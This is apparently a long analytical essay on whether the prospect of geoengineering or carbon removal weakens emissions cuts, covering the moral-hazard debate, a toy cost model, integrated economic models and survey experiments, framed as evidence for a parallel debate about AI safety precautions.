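# Does the promise of a technical fix weaken precaution? Evidence from geoengineering and carbon removal, and what it says about AI safety

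## How a promised climate fix could weaken emissions cuts

Climate policy relies mainly on mitigation, which means cutting the greenhouse gases that people release. Cuts are slow and expensive, and researchers have proposed other ways to limit the damage, such as reflecting sunlight back into space or taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Critics worry that the prospect of a technical fix makes people and governments less willing to cut emissions. If the fix then fails, or deals with only part of the harm, the world may end up worse off than if nobody had proposed it.

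This complaint extends beyond climate. In *Green Moral Hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) trace it through American history and observe that environmentalists often distrust "technofixes" because such fixes excuse people from harder, more systemic changes. Some critics of AI safety plans similarly argue that speculative proposals such as provable safety (mathematical or quantified guarantees about what an AI system will do) or brain emulation (running a detailed computer model of a particular brain) reassure people and so weaken support for precautions available now, such as mandatory rules, slower development or pauses. Climate researchers have tested the corresponding charge in their own field, so their work is the obvious place to look for evidence.

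### What each response can and cannot do

Carbon dioxide traps heat. It also dissolves in seawater, which makes the oceans more acidic and harms organisms that build shells. Emissions cuts address the cause of both problems, but slowly. Ten scientists writing for the non-profit group Novim judged in *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues, 2009) that even aggressive cuts would take several decades to stabilise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and begin to lower it.

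Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification or management (SRM), would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight, chiefly with particles in the stratosphere. The best evidence that it could work comes from volcanoes. In *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen reported that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C the following year. He calculated that keeping about 5.3 million tonnes there would offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and that the cooling would begin within about half a year. The carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere, so the oceans would keep acidifying.

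Crutzen saw an advantage in being able to stop the injections at short notice, after which the atmosphere would return to its earlier state within a few years. The Royal Society (2009), Britain's national academy of science, warned that if greenhouse gases had built up in the meantime, a sudden halt would quickly bring on the warming that the reflecting layer had been preventing. Its report called this the termination effect. Both are right about the physics. How bad a halt would be depends on how much carbon dioxide has accumulated by then, and therefore on whether countries kept cutting emissions.

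Carbon removal, or carbon dioxide removal (CDR), means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it durably, such as in forests, in rock or underground. It acts on the cause of both warming and ocean acidification, as long as the carbon stays stored. Like emissions cuts, it would need decades to make a substantial difference, so Blackstock and colleagues left it out of their study of emergency measures.

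People easily confuse carbon removal with carbon capture and storage, which catches carbon dioxide at a chimney before it reaches the air. Capture at a coal plant prevents a new emission but does not reduce the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere. Capture at a facility that burns wood or crops is an exception, because that carbon came from the air. In a review of geoengineering, Keith (2000) drew the line at emission, classing anything done before it as ordinary pollution control and anything done after it as a countermeasure.

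These differences affect how sensible it is to substitute one response for another. Reliably removing a tonne of carbon dioxide has roughly the same effect as not emitting it, but reflecting sunlight, however much, doesn't stop carbon dioxide from acidifying the oceans.

### The worry before 2009

An earlier version of the argument concerned adaptation, which means adjusting to a changed climate, for example by building sea walls and storm barriers. In the 1990s many advocates of emissions cuts disliked any talk of it. Al Gore, soon to become US vice-president, dismissed it in 1992 as a "kind of laziness", an arrogant faith that people could react in time. By 2007 attitudes had changed. Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007), in *Climate change 2007*, a commentary in *Nature*, called for lifting the taboo on adaptation, partly because any change to the energy system would take so long to affect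 the climate that people would need protection in the meantime.

Adaptation is now an ordinary part of climate policy, but that does not show that the fear of it weakening emissions cuts was groundless. Irvine, Felgenhauer and Turner discuss this in *Mitigation Displacement*, a 2024 article for SRM360, a website on sunlight reflection. They say it is difficult to tell whether emissions would have fallen faster if adaptation and carbon removal had not been considered, and add that opponents of stringent cuts have promoted both as alternatives.

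Keith applied the term "moral hazard" to geoengineering in his 2000 review. He asked whether merely knowing about a cheap and low-risk method would "weaken the political will" to limit warming. In his simplest example, governments postpone effective emissions cuts because they have a cheap biological carbon store, such as a forest. If the store later leaks, the carbon returns to the atmosphere and the governments have lost time they could have used to cut emissions. He also described a harder case, in which a temporary sunshade in space is the best available policy but still encourages countries to retreat from cuts they had agreed to make. Keith reported that policy analysts were already arguing about whether public reports should mention geoengineering, because politicians might take it too seriously.

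This reticence lasted until Crutzen's essay of 2006. Solar geoengineering was then on the fringes of climate research, as SRM360 put it two decades later, and Crutzen had a Nobel Prize. He started from the problem that sulphate particles from burning fuel contribute to more than 500,000 early deaths a year, on the World Health Organization figure he cited, but also cool the planet, so cleaning the air adds to warming. The preferred answer was to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but he judged attempts to do so "grossly unsuccessful". He therefore called for research into stratospheric sulphur, but warned that the option "should not be used to justify inadequate climate policies". He thought the hope that emissions cuts would make it unnecessary looked like "a pious wish".

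Three years later the Royal Society published a year-long study by twelve academics under John Shepherd. It noted that Greenpeace and others had raised the concern that policymakers would treat geoengineering as a "get out of jail free" card. It described the risk as a "premature conviction" that geoengineering had provided insurance. That same summer, Blackstock and colleagues declined to predict in which direction geoengineering research would shift emissions policy. If research showed severe or unpredictable side effects, they reasoned, geoengineering would have little effect on that policy. If the side effects looked small, ocean acidification and the drawbacks of long-term dependence would still be reasons not to rely on it.

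### Why "moral hazard" is a disputed name

In insurance, moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, give the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and grows careless about locking up. Tsipiras and Grant (2022), in *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard of geoengineering?*, treat the climate case as analogous to moral hazard in insurance rather than as an instance of it.

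The analogy is loose because geoengineering has no insurer to pay for the damage. A country that relaxes its emissions cuts has to live in the resulting climate along with everyone else. In *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, Wagner and Merk (2019) argue that the problem is closer to a lack of self-control. They also object that the word "moral" makes any trade-off between solar geoengineering and emissions cuts look like a failing, even when it might be sensible.

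The insurance sense of moral hazard fits better across generations, because people alive now can save money by cutting emissions less and leave the consequences to people who had no say. The legal scholar Lin (2013) described geoengineering in this way, as a temptation to defer costly action to future generations. He was not much concerned with whether it was called moral hazard, risk compensation or political opportunism.

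The alternatives are still worth keeping apart, since they make different claims:

- **Risk compensation** is taking more risk because one feels better protected, whoever bears the loss. A driver who speeds because the car has airbags is compensating for risk, although he may be the one who gets hurt.
- **Crowding out** is one response displacing another. It is a neutral name for a measured effect and leaves open whether the effect is a mistake.
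- **Mitigation deterrence** is the reduction or delay of emissions cuts because of the promise or pursuit of another response, through any channel, including policy and planning. McLaren (2016), in *Mitigation deterrence and the "moral hazard" of solar radiation management*, stresses that much depends on how far people see the fix as a substitute for cuts, whether or not it is one.

Specialists disagree about how certain it is that the promise of a climate fix would weaken emissions cuts. The online summary of *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls crowding out "clearly real". Irvine and his co-authors at SRM360 find it unclear whether, and how much, solar geoengineering would undermine cuts. They may disagree partly because people mean different things by the claim.

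### Four channels

**The public grows complacent.** People who hear that a fix is coming may fly more or stop supporting a carbon tax. Corner and Pidgeon compare this with the "rebound" in energy use, where someone who buys an efficient appliance runs it more. They distinguish between people losing their own motivation and people believing that others will lose theirs. That belief can spread even among people who are still motivated, and someone who expects everyone else to do less may see little point in continuing alone.

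**Governments could choose to cut emissions less because a technical fix looks less expensive, even if nobody feels falsely safe.** Blackstock and colleagues put the direct cost of some sunlight-reflecting schemes at around $30 billion a year, about 0.05% of world output at the time. Keith noted that analysts in 2000 saw the cost of cutting emissions rising steeply beyond a reduction of about half, while each further unit of reflected sunlight costs about the same as the last or less. A finance ministry that compared only these figures would be tempted to rely on reflecting sunlight instead of making deeper cuts. But direct costs leave out side effects, ocean acidification and the commitment to keep reflecting sunlight, so even an honest comparison can lead to the wrong choice.

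**Interested parties use the promise as an argument for delay.** An oil company can gain from promoting a fix it doesn't believe in. Clive Hamilton, a critic of geoengineering writing in the EuTRACE Journal (2013), cites carbon capture and storage as a precedent. Australia and the United States announced that they would not ratify the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997 and, by his account, promoted capture technology instead. He thought governments and energy companies were avoiding involvement in geoengineering research only because they feared looking evasive. SRM360 reported in 2024 that hardly anyone had yet argued openly for using solar geoengineering as a reason to delay cuts, though it expected some interest groups to do so. Suspicion of such motives extended even to Blackstock's group. Its convener, Steven Koonin, was chief scientist of the oil company BP when the group met, and a note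 in the study explains that BP neither paid for it nor influenced it.

**Planners count on a fix that does not arrive.** Suppose a climate target allows 100 units of further emissions, and planners assume that someone will remove 30 units later in the century. They can then permit 130 units now. If the removal never happens, emissions exceed the target by 30 units, even though every official followed the plan and public opinion did not change. Keith's leaky forest is an example. This problem applies most directly to carbon removal, which planners can enter in the same accounts as emissions.

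The channels can operate independently, so a finding that the public does not grow complacent would not rule out mitigation deterrence through the other three.

### The opposite hypothesis

Hearing about a drastic fix might also push people towards emissions cuts. If respectable scientists are discussing whether to dim the sun, people may conclude that the situation is worse than they thought. Wagner and Zizzamia call such effects "inverse moral hazards", and want opponents of solar geoengineering to try to produce them by using the subject to draw attention to the underlying problem.

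The idea that geoengineering could encourage people to cut emissions gained support from a few focus groups held for the Royal Society's report. Corner and Pidgeon report that several participants disliked geoengineering but said they would save more energy themselves if they saw government and industry investing in it. This response seemed strongest among people sceptical about climate change. The sample was small, and people do not always predict their own behaviour accurately.

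Alarm is only one possible explanation for such a response. Those participants may instead have been reacting to a sign that the authorities were finally taking the problem seriously. Or the explanation may be political. People who dislike regulation may play down climate change because they object to the usual remedies, and may accept the danger more readily once they hear of a remedy they don't object to. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Could geoengineering cool the climate change debate?* makes this argument and suggests that geoengineering could make the debate less polarised. Alarm should affect people of all political views, whereas the political explanation predicts a change mainly among opponents of regulation. Neither guarantees more support for emissions cuts, since a person can come to fear climate change more and still prefer geoengineering to cuts.

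### Which evidence tests which channel

Doing somewhat less of one thing because another has become available is often reasonable, so this section starts with a simple model of the trade-off to show when reduced emissions cuts would be an error. It then turns to survey experiments, first on solar geoengineering and then on carbon removal, in which researchers randomly give respondents different information and compare their answers. This is a good way to test for public complacency and to test the alarm hypothesis. Next are experiments in which participants can choose the fix themselves, which record decisions as well as opinions and give some view of how people calculate.

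Neither method covers ministries or oil companies, so evidence about deliberate calculation by governments and the arguments of interested parties has to come from how negotiators, officials and firms behave. This evidence is closer to the decisions that matter, but nobody can rerun the same years without the fix on offer, and researchers therefore disagree about how much it shows. Analysts can see reliance on a fix that may not arrive by comparing the carbon removal assumed in emissions plans with the removal that exists. The comparison with provable safety and brain emulation depends on all of these results, because an AI proposal might weaken precaution through only one channel.

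## Telling a reasonable trade-off from a mistaken one

If a second way of limiting climate damage works, a sensible planner will cut emissions somewhat less. Smaller emissions cuts are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a mistake. Even a driver who speeds because the car has seat belts may be acting rationally. As Wagner points out in his book *Geoengineering*, driving faster has advantages, and seat belts make it less dangerous.

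Reynolds (2014), in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern*, applied this reasoning to geoengineering. He concluded that the worry about weaker emissions cuts is no reason to restrict research if the goal is to minimise climate risks, although he identified three ways in which weaker cuts could do real harm. His argument rests on the economics of substitutes. When two goods serve the same purpose and one becomes cheaper, people usually buy less of the other and are better off. He argued that cutting emissions less in response to geoengineering could likewise bring net benefits to people and the environment. Emissions cuts might even increase through an income effect, because cheaper protection would leave people with more money, some of which they could spend on cuts.

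The argument doesn't depend on measuring costs and benefits in money. In their review of the field, *Solar Geoengineering*, Parson and Keith (2024) point out that someone who cares about protecting rights would accept fewer emissions cuts if another response protected those rights as well. They argue that on any view that treats cuts as a means to something else, having solar geoengineering available delays the best schedule of cuts, as having adaptation or carbon removal does.

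### A toy model

A small calculation shows how much emissions cuts should shrink when the fix may not work. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Let the whole climate problem have size 1. Emissions cuts deal with a part of it, *a*, and the fix deals with another part, *g*, which leaves 1 − *a* − *g*. The cuts cost *a*²/2 and the remaining problem does damage of (1 − *a* − *g*)²/2. The squares mean that each extra bit of cutting costs more than the last, and so does each extra bit of damage. The planner wants the smallest total:

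*a*²/2 + (1 − *a* − *g*)²/2

The total is smallest when the cost of cutting a little more equals the saving. Here that cost is *a* and the saving is 1 − *a* − *g*.

- **With no fix**, *g* = 0, so *a* = 1 − *a*. The planner chooses *a* = 0.5, at a total cost of 0.25.
- **With a fix that certainly delivers 0.4**, *a* = 0.6 − *a*. The planner chooses *a* = 0.3, at a total cost of 0.09. Cuts have fallen by two-fifths and the outcome is better.
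- **With a fix that delivers 0.4 with probability one half and otherwise nothing**, the planner has to choose before knowing which will happen. The saving is now the average of 0.6 − *a* and 1 − *a*, which is 0.8 − *a*. Setting *a* = 0.8 − *a* gives *a* = 0.4.

The table compares this last choice with two mistakes a planner might make when the fix has an even chance of working.

| Planner's view of the fix | Cuts (*a*) | Cost of cuts | Damage if the fix works | Damage if it fails | Expected total |
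|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats it as certain | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.19 |
| Gives it its true odds | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0.18 |
| Ignores it | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.19 |

Trusting the fix completely and ignoring it completely lead to equal losses because of two assumptions. Costs and damage are both quadratic, so the loss from a wrong choice depends only on how far *a* is from the best value, not on the direction. The odds are also even, so the best value is exactly halfway between 0.3 and 0.5.

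When the odds change, the two mistakes are no longer equally bad. If the fix has a one in four chance of working, the best choice is 0.45, and treating the fix as certain leads to nine times the loss of ignoring it. At three in four, ignoring the fix is the worse mistake by the same factor.

Steeper damage also makes the losses from the two errors unequal. Suppose damage follows the fourth power of the remaining problem, (1 − *a* − *g*)⁴, and the odds are even again. A planner who ignores the fix chooses 0.5, and one who trusts it completely chooses about 0.22. The best choice is about 0.41, with an expected cost of 0.145, compared with 0.156 for ignoring the fix and 0.220 for trusting it. Measured against the best choice, the loss from trusting the fix is nearly seven times the loss from ignoring it. Uncertainty also matters more here. A fix that certainly delivered 0.2 would justify reducing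 cuts to about 0.35, but an even chance of 0.4, which is the same on average, justifies reducing them only to 0.41.

An irreversible loss has a similar effect. Suppose we add a one-off loss of 0.1, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, to the example with squares, and it occurs if the remaining problem exceeds 0.65. Only the planner who cuts by 0.3 can incur this loss, because 0.7 of the problem remains if the fix fails. That planner's expected cost rises from 0.19 to 0.24, while the others' costs stay the same.

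### Objections to the substitution argument

The toy model assumes that the people who decide on emissions cuts suffer all the damage, but much of it falls on other countries and later generations. Suppose the people deciding pay the full cost of cuts but bear only half the damage. Even if they correctly judge the odds that the fix will work, they will choose *a* = 0.27, which is lower than the choice of a planner who bears all the damage and wrongly thinks the fix is certain. Most of this shortfall is not due to the fix, because the same people would choose only 0.33 without one. Parson and Keith similarly point out that emissions cuts were inadequate long before solar geoengineering entered the debate.

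The risks of the fix itself can also fall on people who didn't choose it, even when the trade-off is good for the world on average. Parson and Keith report that in simulations where solar geoengineering brings the climate closer to its earlier state almost everywhere, some climate variables still move further from that state over 0.5% to 2% of the Earth's surface.

The fix does not reduce some harms at all. If reflecting sunlight removes 0.4 of the warming but none of the ocean acidification, a planner who enters *g* = 0.4 for the whole climate problem overstates the benefit of reflecting sunlight.

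A more basic objection is that cutting emissions is a duty, so nobody may trade cuts for something else. Parson and Keith reply that this view sets no limit on cuts short of spending all of society's resources on them. Their challenge is fair, but it doesn't refute the objection, because a duty not to harm others can have a definite limit, such as ending net emissions by a certain date. A factory that poisons a river is also still at fault if it offers the people downstream a filter.

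Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, object to framing the choice as cuts or a fix. They argue that an insurer can only set the terms and price of its coverage, but a government can adopt a fix and also pass measures that keep cuts from falling. They therefore want researchers to compare packages of policies. In the toy model, a law requiring cuts of at least 0.4 would prevent the harmful mistake of treating the fix as certain while keeping any benefit the fix brings. Jebari and colleagues also warn that talk of moral hazard may itself encourage people to see the fix as a substitute for cuts.

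Their further claim is that substitution isn't really an option because the world needs both cuts and carbon removal. This is too strong. Needing both rules out replacing cuts entirely, but it doesn't settle whether cuts should be somewhat smaller. In the toy model, even the planner with a perfectly reliable fix still cuts by 0.3.

### What fuller models find

Economists have worked out the best mix of climate responses using models that follow the economy and the climate over centuries. Belaia (2019), in *Optimal Climate Strategy with Mitigation, Carbon Removal, and Solar Geoengineering*, added carbon removal and solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight) to DICE, a widely used model in which a single planner chooses climate policy for the whole world. She treated solar geoengineering as free to carry out but with harmful side effects. In her model, using enough to offset a doubling of carbon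 dioxide would do damage equal to about 2.2% of world output, as much as the warming it prevented.

With emissions cuts alone, Belaia's planner reaches zero emissions in 2120 and warming levels off at 4°C. Adding solar geoengineering holds warming to 3°C, although emissions peak a little higher and later, and the best carbon tax in 2030 is 30% lower than with cuts alone. If the planner adds carbon removal instead, the tax is only 3% lower than with cuts alone, because the planner uses removal mainly in the distant future, once emissions can't be cut any further. When all three are available, the planner starts solar geoengineering alongside cuts, and carbon removal later makes it possible to phase out the solar geoengineering.

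The amount of substitution depends heavily on the side effects. In the version with all three responses, net emissions reach zero in 2142. If the side effects are a tenth as large, that date moves to 2230 and total industrial emissions more than double. Belaia acknowledged that there was no real evidence for setting the size of the side effects, so it is unclear whether delaying the end of emissions by 88 years would be sensible or a serious mistake. Her planner also has perfect foresight, so the 30% reduction is what a decision-maker who never errs would choose, not a forecast of what governments will do.

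Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, added the danger that a solar geoengineering programme suddenly stops. A put is a financial contract that limits the owner's losses, and here it stands for a cap on warming. Carbon dioxide can keep building up while the programme runs, and they call the warming that the programme masks "ecological debt". A sudden stop does more harm the longer people have relied on the programme.

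In the main version of the model, a country suffering badly from heat starts the programme when warming reaches 2°C, and then prevents any further warming. By then, the air contains about 512 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, compared with 427 today. Each year the programme has a 0.5% chance of ending for good. Its end would permanently reduce the economy's productivity by about 1% if carbon dioxide were at 600 ppm and 12.5% if it were at 800 ppm, in addition to the damage from the returning warming.

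Hartzmark and Shue measured the case for emissions cuts by the carbon price, which they set equal to the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. At a concentration of 600 ppm, the price is about $121 a tonne without solar geoengineering and $33 if the programme is certain to continue. A government that set the $33 price while its programme could stop would make the same mistake as the planner who treats the fix as certain. The price stays above zero even with a perfectly reliable programme, because it includes a charge for ocean acidification and other harms that cooling doesn't prevent. Hartzmark and Shue set this charge at $20 a tonne at today's concentration and acknowledge that estimates of the damage are very limited.

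If the programme can fail, the price starts to rise again as hidden warming builds up. Above about 665 ppm, the price is higher than it would be without solar geoengineering, so a sensible planner who depends on the fix would have stronger reasons to cut emissions than one who never had it.

The risk of termination also changes how solar geoengineering and carbon removal interact. A solar geoengineering programme that is certain to continue makes carbon removal less valuable, because it lowers the carbon price that companies earn for removing carbon. If the programme could stop, removal becomes the only way to eliminate the warming that the programme masks. At 650 ppm of carbon dioxide, this risk makes a breakthrough in removal nearly three times as valuable to its inventor as under a perfectly reliable programme. Even so, the two technologies can support each other only once carbon dioxide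 reaches about 706 ppm. Until then, solar geoengineering still weakens the incentive to develop removal.

Hartzmark and Shue found that having solar geoengineering available raises welfare by the equivalent of 0.015% of consumption, as seen from today. The result reverses if programmes last only 25 years on average and stopping them does more harm at moderate levels of carbon dioxide. The gain grows to 0.038% if governments set carbon taxes at only half the proper level, since a fix is worth more when emissions cuts are too weak. But Hartzmark and Shue fixed that half in advance, so their calculation leaves out what critics fear most, that the prospect of a fix would itself lead governments to tax carbon further below the proper level.

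### A test for over-reliance

These models describe how an ideal planner would respond. Wagner accepts that small trade-offs between climate responses can be rational, but says the worry is about "the irrational, fickle world we inhabit". In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, Lin drew on research into risk compensation and mental shortcuts and concluded that geoengineering would probably undermine other climate efforts. Telling whether people have made a mistake requires comparing how much they rely on the fix with the amount it would deliver if it worked, multiplied by the chance that it works.

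In the toy model, the probability-weighted delivery is half of 0.4, or 0.2. Choosing cuts of *a* makes sense only if the planner is counting on the fix to deliver 1 − 2*a*. Cuts of 0.3 therefore imply reliance on 0.4, twice the justified amount. Cuts of 0.45 imply reliance on just 0.1, which is too little, even though the fix has reduced cuts from the 0.5 the planner would have chosen without it.

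The comparison is easier when planners state openly how much they are relying on a fix. In the earlier carbon-budget example, they counted on 30 units of later removal. If there is a one-in-three chance of getting all 30 units and otherwise none, the expected removal is 10 units, and the plan relies on 20 too many. If damage rises steeply or is irreversible, even 10 units would be too much to count on. The later section on carbon removal examines whether real plans over-rely on removal in this way.

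A survey can show that reading about a fix reduces people's support for emissions cuts. By the same test, whether they are wrong depends on what they think the fix will deliver, how likely they think it is to work, and whether those beliefs are reasonable. This is easier to judge in laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the odds. Parson and Keith doubt that anyone can settle the matter by observation outside the laboratory, since nobody can see how much governments would have cut emissions without the fix. Written plans avoid part of that difficulty because they show how much they rely on the fix, but specialists can still disagree about the odds. If a plan assumes the fix will deliver more than even the optimists expect, it relies on the fix too much, whichever specialists are right.

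## What survey experiments on solar geoengineering found

People who have just read about solar geoengineering should support emissions cuts less than similar people who haven't if the prospect makes them complacent, and more if it alarms them. Researchers can compare the two groups because most people don't already know about the subject. Kaitlin Raimi, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, estimated in the Resources podcast interview *Nature vs. Unnature* that only about 15% to 25% of people know what solar geoengineering is.

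Researchers randomly assign some people to read about solar geoengineering and others to read a different text or none, so the groups are similar on average in age, politics and concern about the climate. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text is the likely cause.

Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. For example, on a five-point question with an SD of 1.35 points, an effect of 0.1 SD would be a change of about 0.14 points in the average answer, as if one person in seven had moved one step along the scale.

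### Eight experiments that disagree

Two teams found that information about solar geoengineering increased support for cutting emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) let about 650 people in Germany spend their own money on carbon offsets, which pay for emissions reductions elsewhere. Those who had read about putting particles into the stratosphere were willing to pay more. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote in a hypothetical referendum on a national carbon tax. Reading about solar geoengineering raised support among people with egalitarian and communitarian outlooks, but not among others.

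Several teams found no clear change. Fairbrother (2016) told people in Britain, in a couple of sentences, that scientists were developing mirrors in space and reflective particles to cool the Earth. This made no significant difference to their willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy or to their trust in climate science. Austin and Converse (2021) had Americans read a news article about solar geoengineering and found no significant effect on their commitment to cutting emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, gave 2,284 Americans money that they could donate to a climate charity, and again found no significant effect. Researchers at the University of Chicago surveyed 2,509 Americans in April 2024 about eight climate policies and also found no significant effect.

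Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) did find a fall in support among Americans, and its size depended on how they described geoengineering.

In the largest test, Merk and Wagner showed advertisements for an American environmental group to about 340,000 Facebook users and counted how many responded (*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, 2024). Most of their comparisons showed no significant difference, but there were some important exceptions.

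| Experiment | Participants | What the test group read | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz | About 650, Germany | Information on stratospheric particles | Willingness to pay for carbon offsets | Higher |
| Fairbrother | Britain | Brief mention of mirrors and particles | Willingness to pay energy taxes | No significant change |
| Raimi and colleagues | US | Optimistic, moderate or disastrous description | Support for emissions cuts | Lower with the optimistic and disastrous descriptions |
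| Cherry and colleagues | US | Information on solar geoengineering | Vote on a hypothetical carbon tax | Higher among egalitarians and communitarians |
| Austin and Converse | US | News article | Commitment to cutting emissions | No significant change |
| Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo | 2,284, US | Neutral text with risks and benefits | Donations, petition clicks, carbon tax support, personal intentions | No significant change; largest estimate about −0.06 SD |
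| Merk and Wagner | About 340,000, US | Facebook advertisements | Page likes and newsletter sign-ups | Mostly no change; fewer sign-ups among liberals |
| University of Chicago | 2,509, US | Balanced text, with or without a message about cutting emissions | Support for eight policies | +0.053 SD for both messages together, not significant |

The experiments differ in the information they gave people, the comparisons they used and the tasks they set, and some have faults that could produce a false result or hide a real one. Counting the results for each side would therefore be a poor way to settle the matter.

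### What the comparison group reads

A text about solar geoengineering also reminds people of climate change. If the comparison group reads nothing about the climate, any difference between the groups could come from the reminder. Suppose the reminder raises support for emissions cuts by 0.1 SD and the news of a fix lowers it by 0.1 SD. Researchers would find no difference and might conclude that learning about solar geoengineering has no effect on support for cuts.

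Respondents may also guess a study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. If every question is about the climate, the purpose is easy to guess, and the study may attract people who already hold strong views on the subject.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo designed their experiment around both problems. They advertised it as a survey on current topics, and each participant read three texts in random order. Two were always about abortion and CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. The third varied:

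- 910 people read about climate change and then solar geoengineering, including its risks and benefits.
- 678 people read the same passage about climate change, followed by ordinary ways of cutting emissions.
- 696 people read about racism and nothing about the climate.

Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, which they could keep or give to a charity for the climate, global poverty or the long-term future. They could also click on links to real petitions, including one about climate action. Participants then said whether they supported a carbon tax and how likely they were to reduce their own emissions in the next year. To encourage honest answers to these two questions, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo asked participants to predict how others would respond. They paid a bonus to the one-third of participants whose answers were most "surprisingly common", meaning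 more common than participants as a whole had predicted.

| Outcome | Racism text | Ordinary climate text | Solar geoengineering text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to the climate charity | 14.8% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| Average climate donation | 3.16p | 3.32p | 3.40p |
| Clicked on the climate petition | 15.8% | 16.2% | 15.3% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Intention to reduce own emissions (1–5) | 3.29 | 3.45 | 3.25 |

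In their main analysis, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo compared people who had read about solar geoengineering with people who had read about racism, and none of the five differences was significant. They had also included an ordinary climate text to separate the effect of solar geoengineering from the effect of thinking about the climate. Compared with people who read that text, those who read about solar geoengineering scored 0.20 points (about 0.14 SD) lower on their intention to reduce emissions, a difference that was significant at the strict threshold they had set.

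Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo do not regard this difference as moral hazard, because the solar geoengineering group was not significantly less willing to reduce emissions than the people who had read about racism. That is reasonable, since the ordinary climate text described ways of cutting emissions, which may have encouraged people to try them. On this reading, the solar geoengineering text lacked that encouragement but did not make anyone complacent. The difference would still matter if newspapers wrote about solar geoengineering instead of emissions cuts. However, it appeared in only one of five outcomes, in an analysis that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo had not planned.

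The Chicago researchers handled the problem more simply. All their respondents first read the same explanation of how carbon dioxide warms the planet. One group read nothing more, a second read about cutting emissions, a third read about solar geoengineering, and a fourth read about both. So everyone had thought about climate change before the groups diverged, and the comparison group had not read about any solution that might have changed its answers.

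Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo graded five earlier papers on whether they hid their purpose from participants, controlled for the mention of climate change and measured real behaviour. None did all three. They observe that studies that did better on these standards were more likely to find no moral hazard. Five papers are too few to establish this pattern, especially since they chose the standards after seeing the results.

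### Adjusting for answers given after the text

Researchers often adjust their results for differences between respondents, such as age or politics. This is useful when they measured those differences before anyone read the text. Adjusting for answers people gave afterwards can produce a false effect, because the text may have changed those answers.

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. In each, 50 are anxious by temperament and would pay €20 for carbon offsets, and 50 are calm and would pay €10. One group reads about solar geoengineering, which doesn't change what anyone would pay but leads 25 of the calm people to say they are worried about the climate. A researcher then compares only the people who say they are worried. In the group that read nothing, these are the 50 anxious people, who pay €20 each. In the other group, they are the 50 anxious people and 25 calm ones, who pay €16.67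 on average. Reading about solar geoengineering seems to have reduced payments by €3.33, but the average is lower only because it includes the 25 calm people.

The error can also go the other way. If the text had led 25 anxious people to call themselves calm, comparing only the people who say they are calm would show a false increase of the same size.

The two experiments that found more support for emissions cuts were by Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz and by Cherry and colleagues. The Chicago researchers pointed out that the main analyses in both adjusted for answers participants gave after reading the text. The results may still be right, but they are weaker evidence for the alarm hypothesis than a plain comparison of the groups would be.

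Adjusting for respondents' earlier answers makes a study's estimates more precise. Before showing any messages, the Chicago researchers asked respondents about their politics, their concern about global warming, how much they blamed humans for it and whether they felt able to do anything about it. These answers predicted most of the variation in policy support. With about 630 people in each group, an unadjusted comparison of two groups would have had a margin of error of about ±0.11 SD. The adjustment reduced it to about ±0.06 SD.

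### What a non-significant result rules out

The Chicago respondents who read both messages supported climate policies slightly more than those who read neither, by 0.053 standard deviations. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.099). If the messages had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

That does not show that the effect was zero. The estimate and its *p*-value imply a standard error (typical sampling error) of about 0.032 SD, which gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, of about −0.01 to +0.12 SD. The messages could have raised support by as much as 0.12 SD, but the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 0.01 SD. This is stronger evidence against complacency than "no significant effect" suggests.

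However, this result is for the two messages together, and the message about cutting emissions could have raised support and hidden a fall caused by the one about solar geoengineering. The estimate for the solar geoengineering message alone was also slightly positive and not significant. The groups were of similar size, so its margin of error must have been about the same. A fall of more than about 0.06 SD is therefore unlikely, even if the estimate was barely above zero.

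Some groups may also have reacted in opposite directions. Among people who said they were slightly or not at all concerned about global warming, information about solar geoengineering raised policy support by about 0.12 SD. Among liberals, the estimate was slightly negative. Neither group's response differed significantly from that of other respondents, although both differences were close to significance. Liberals may have had less room to increase their support, since many already supported nearly every policy on the list. Cherry and colleagues found an increase among people with egalitarian and communitarian views, many of whom are probably liberals, so the two experiments produced different results about who becomes more supportive of emissions cuts.

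The Chicago researchers found much clearer effects on what people believed. Reading about solar geoengineering made people agree more strongly, by 0.195 SD, that without emissions cuts the world might have to use unproven and harmful technologies, and less strongly, by 0.144 SD, that technology could solve global warming without significant cuts. Complacency would have shifted both answers in the opposite direction. People seem to have taken solar geoengineering as a warning, as the alarm hypothesis predicts, but this did little to change the policies they supported.

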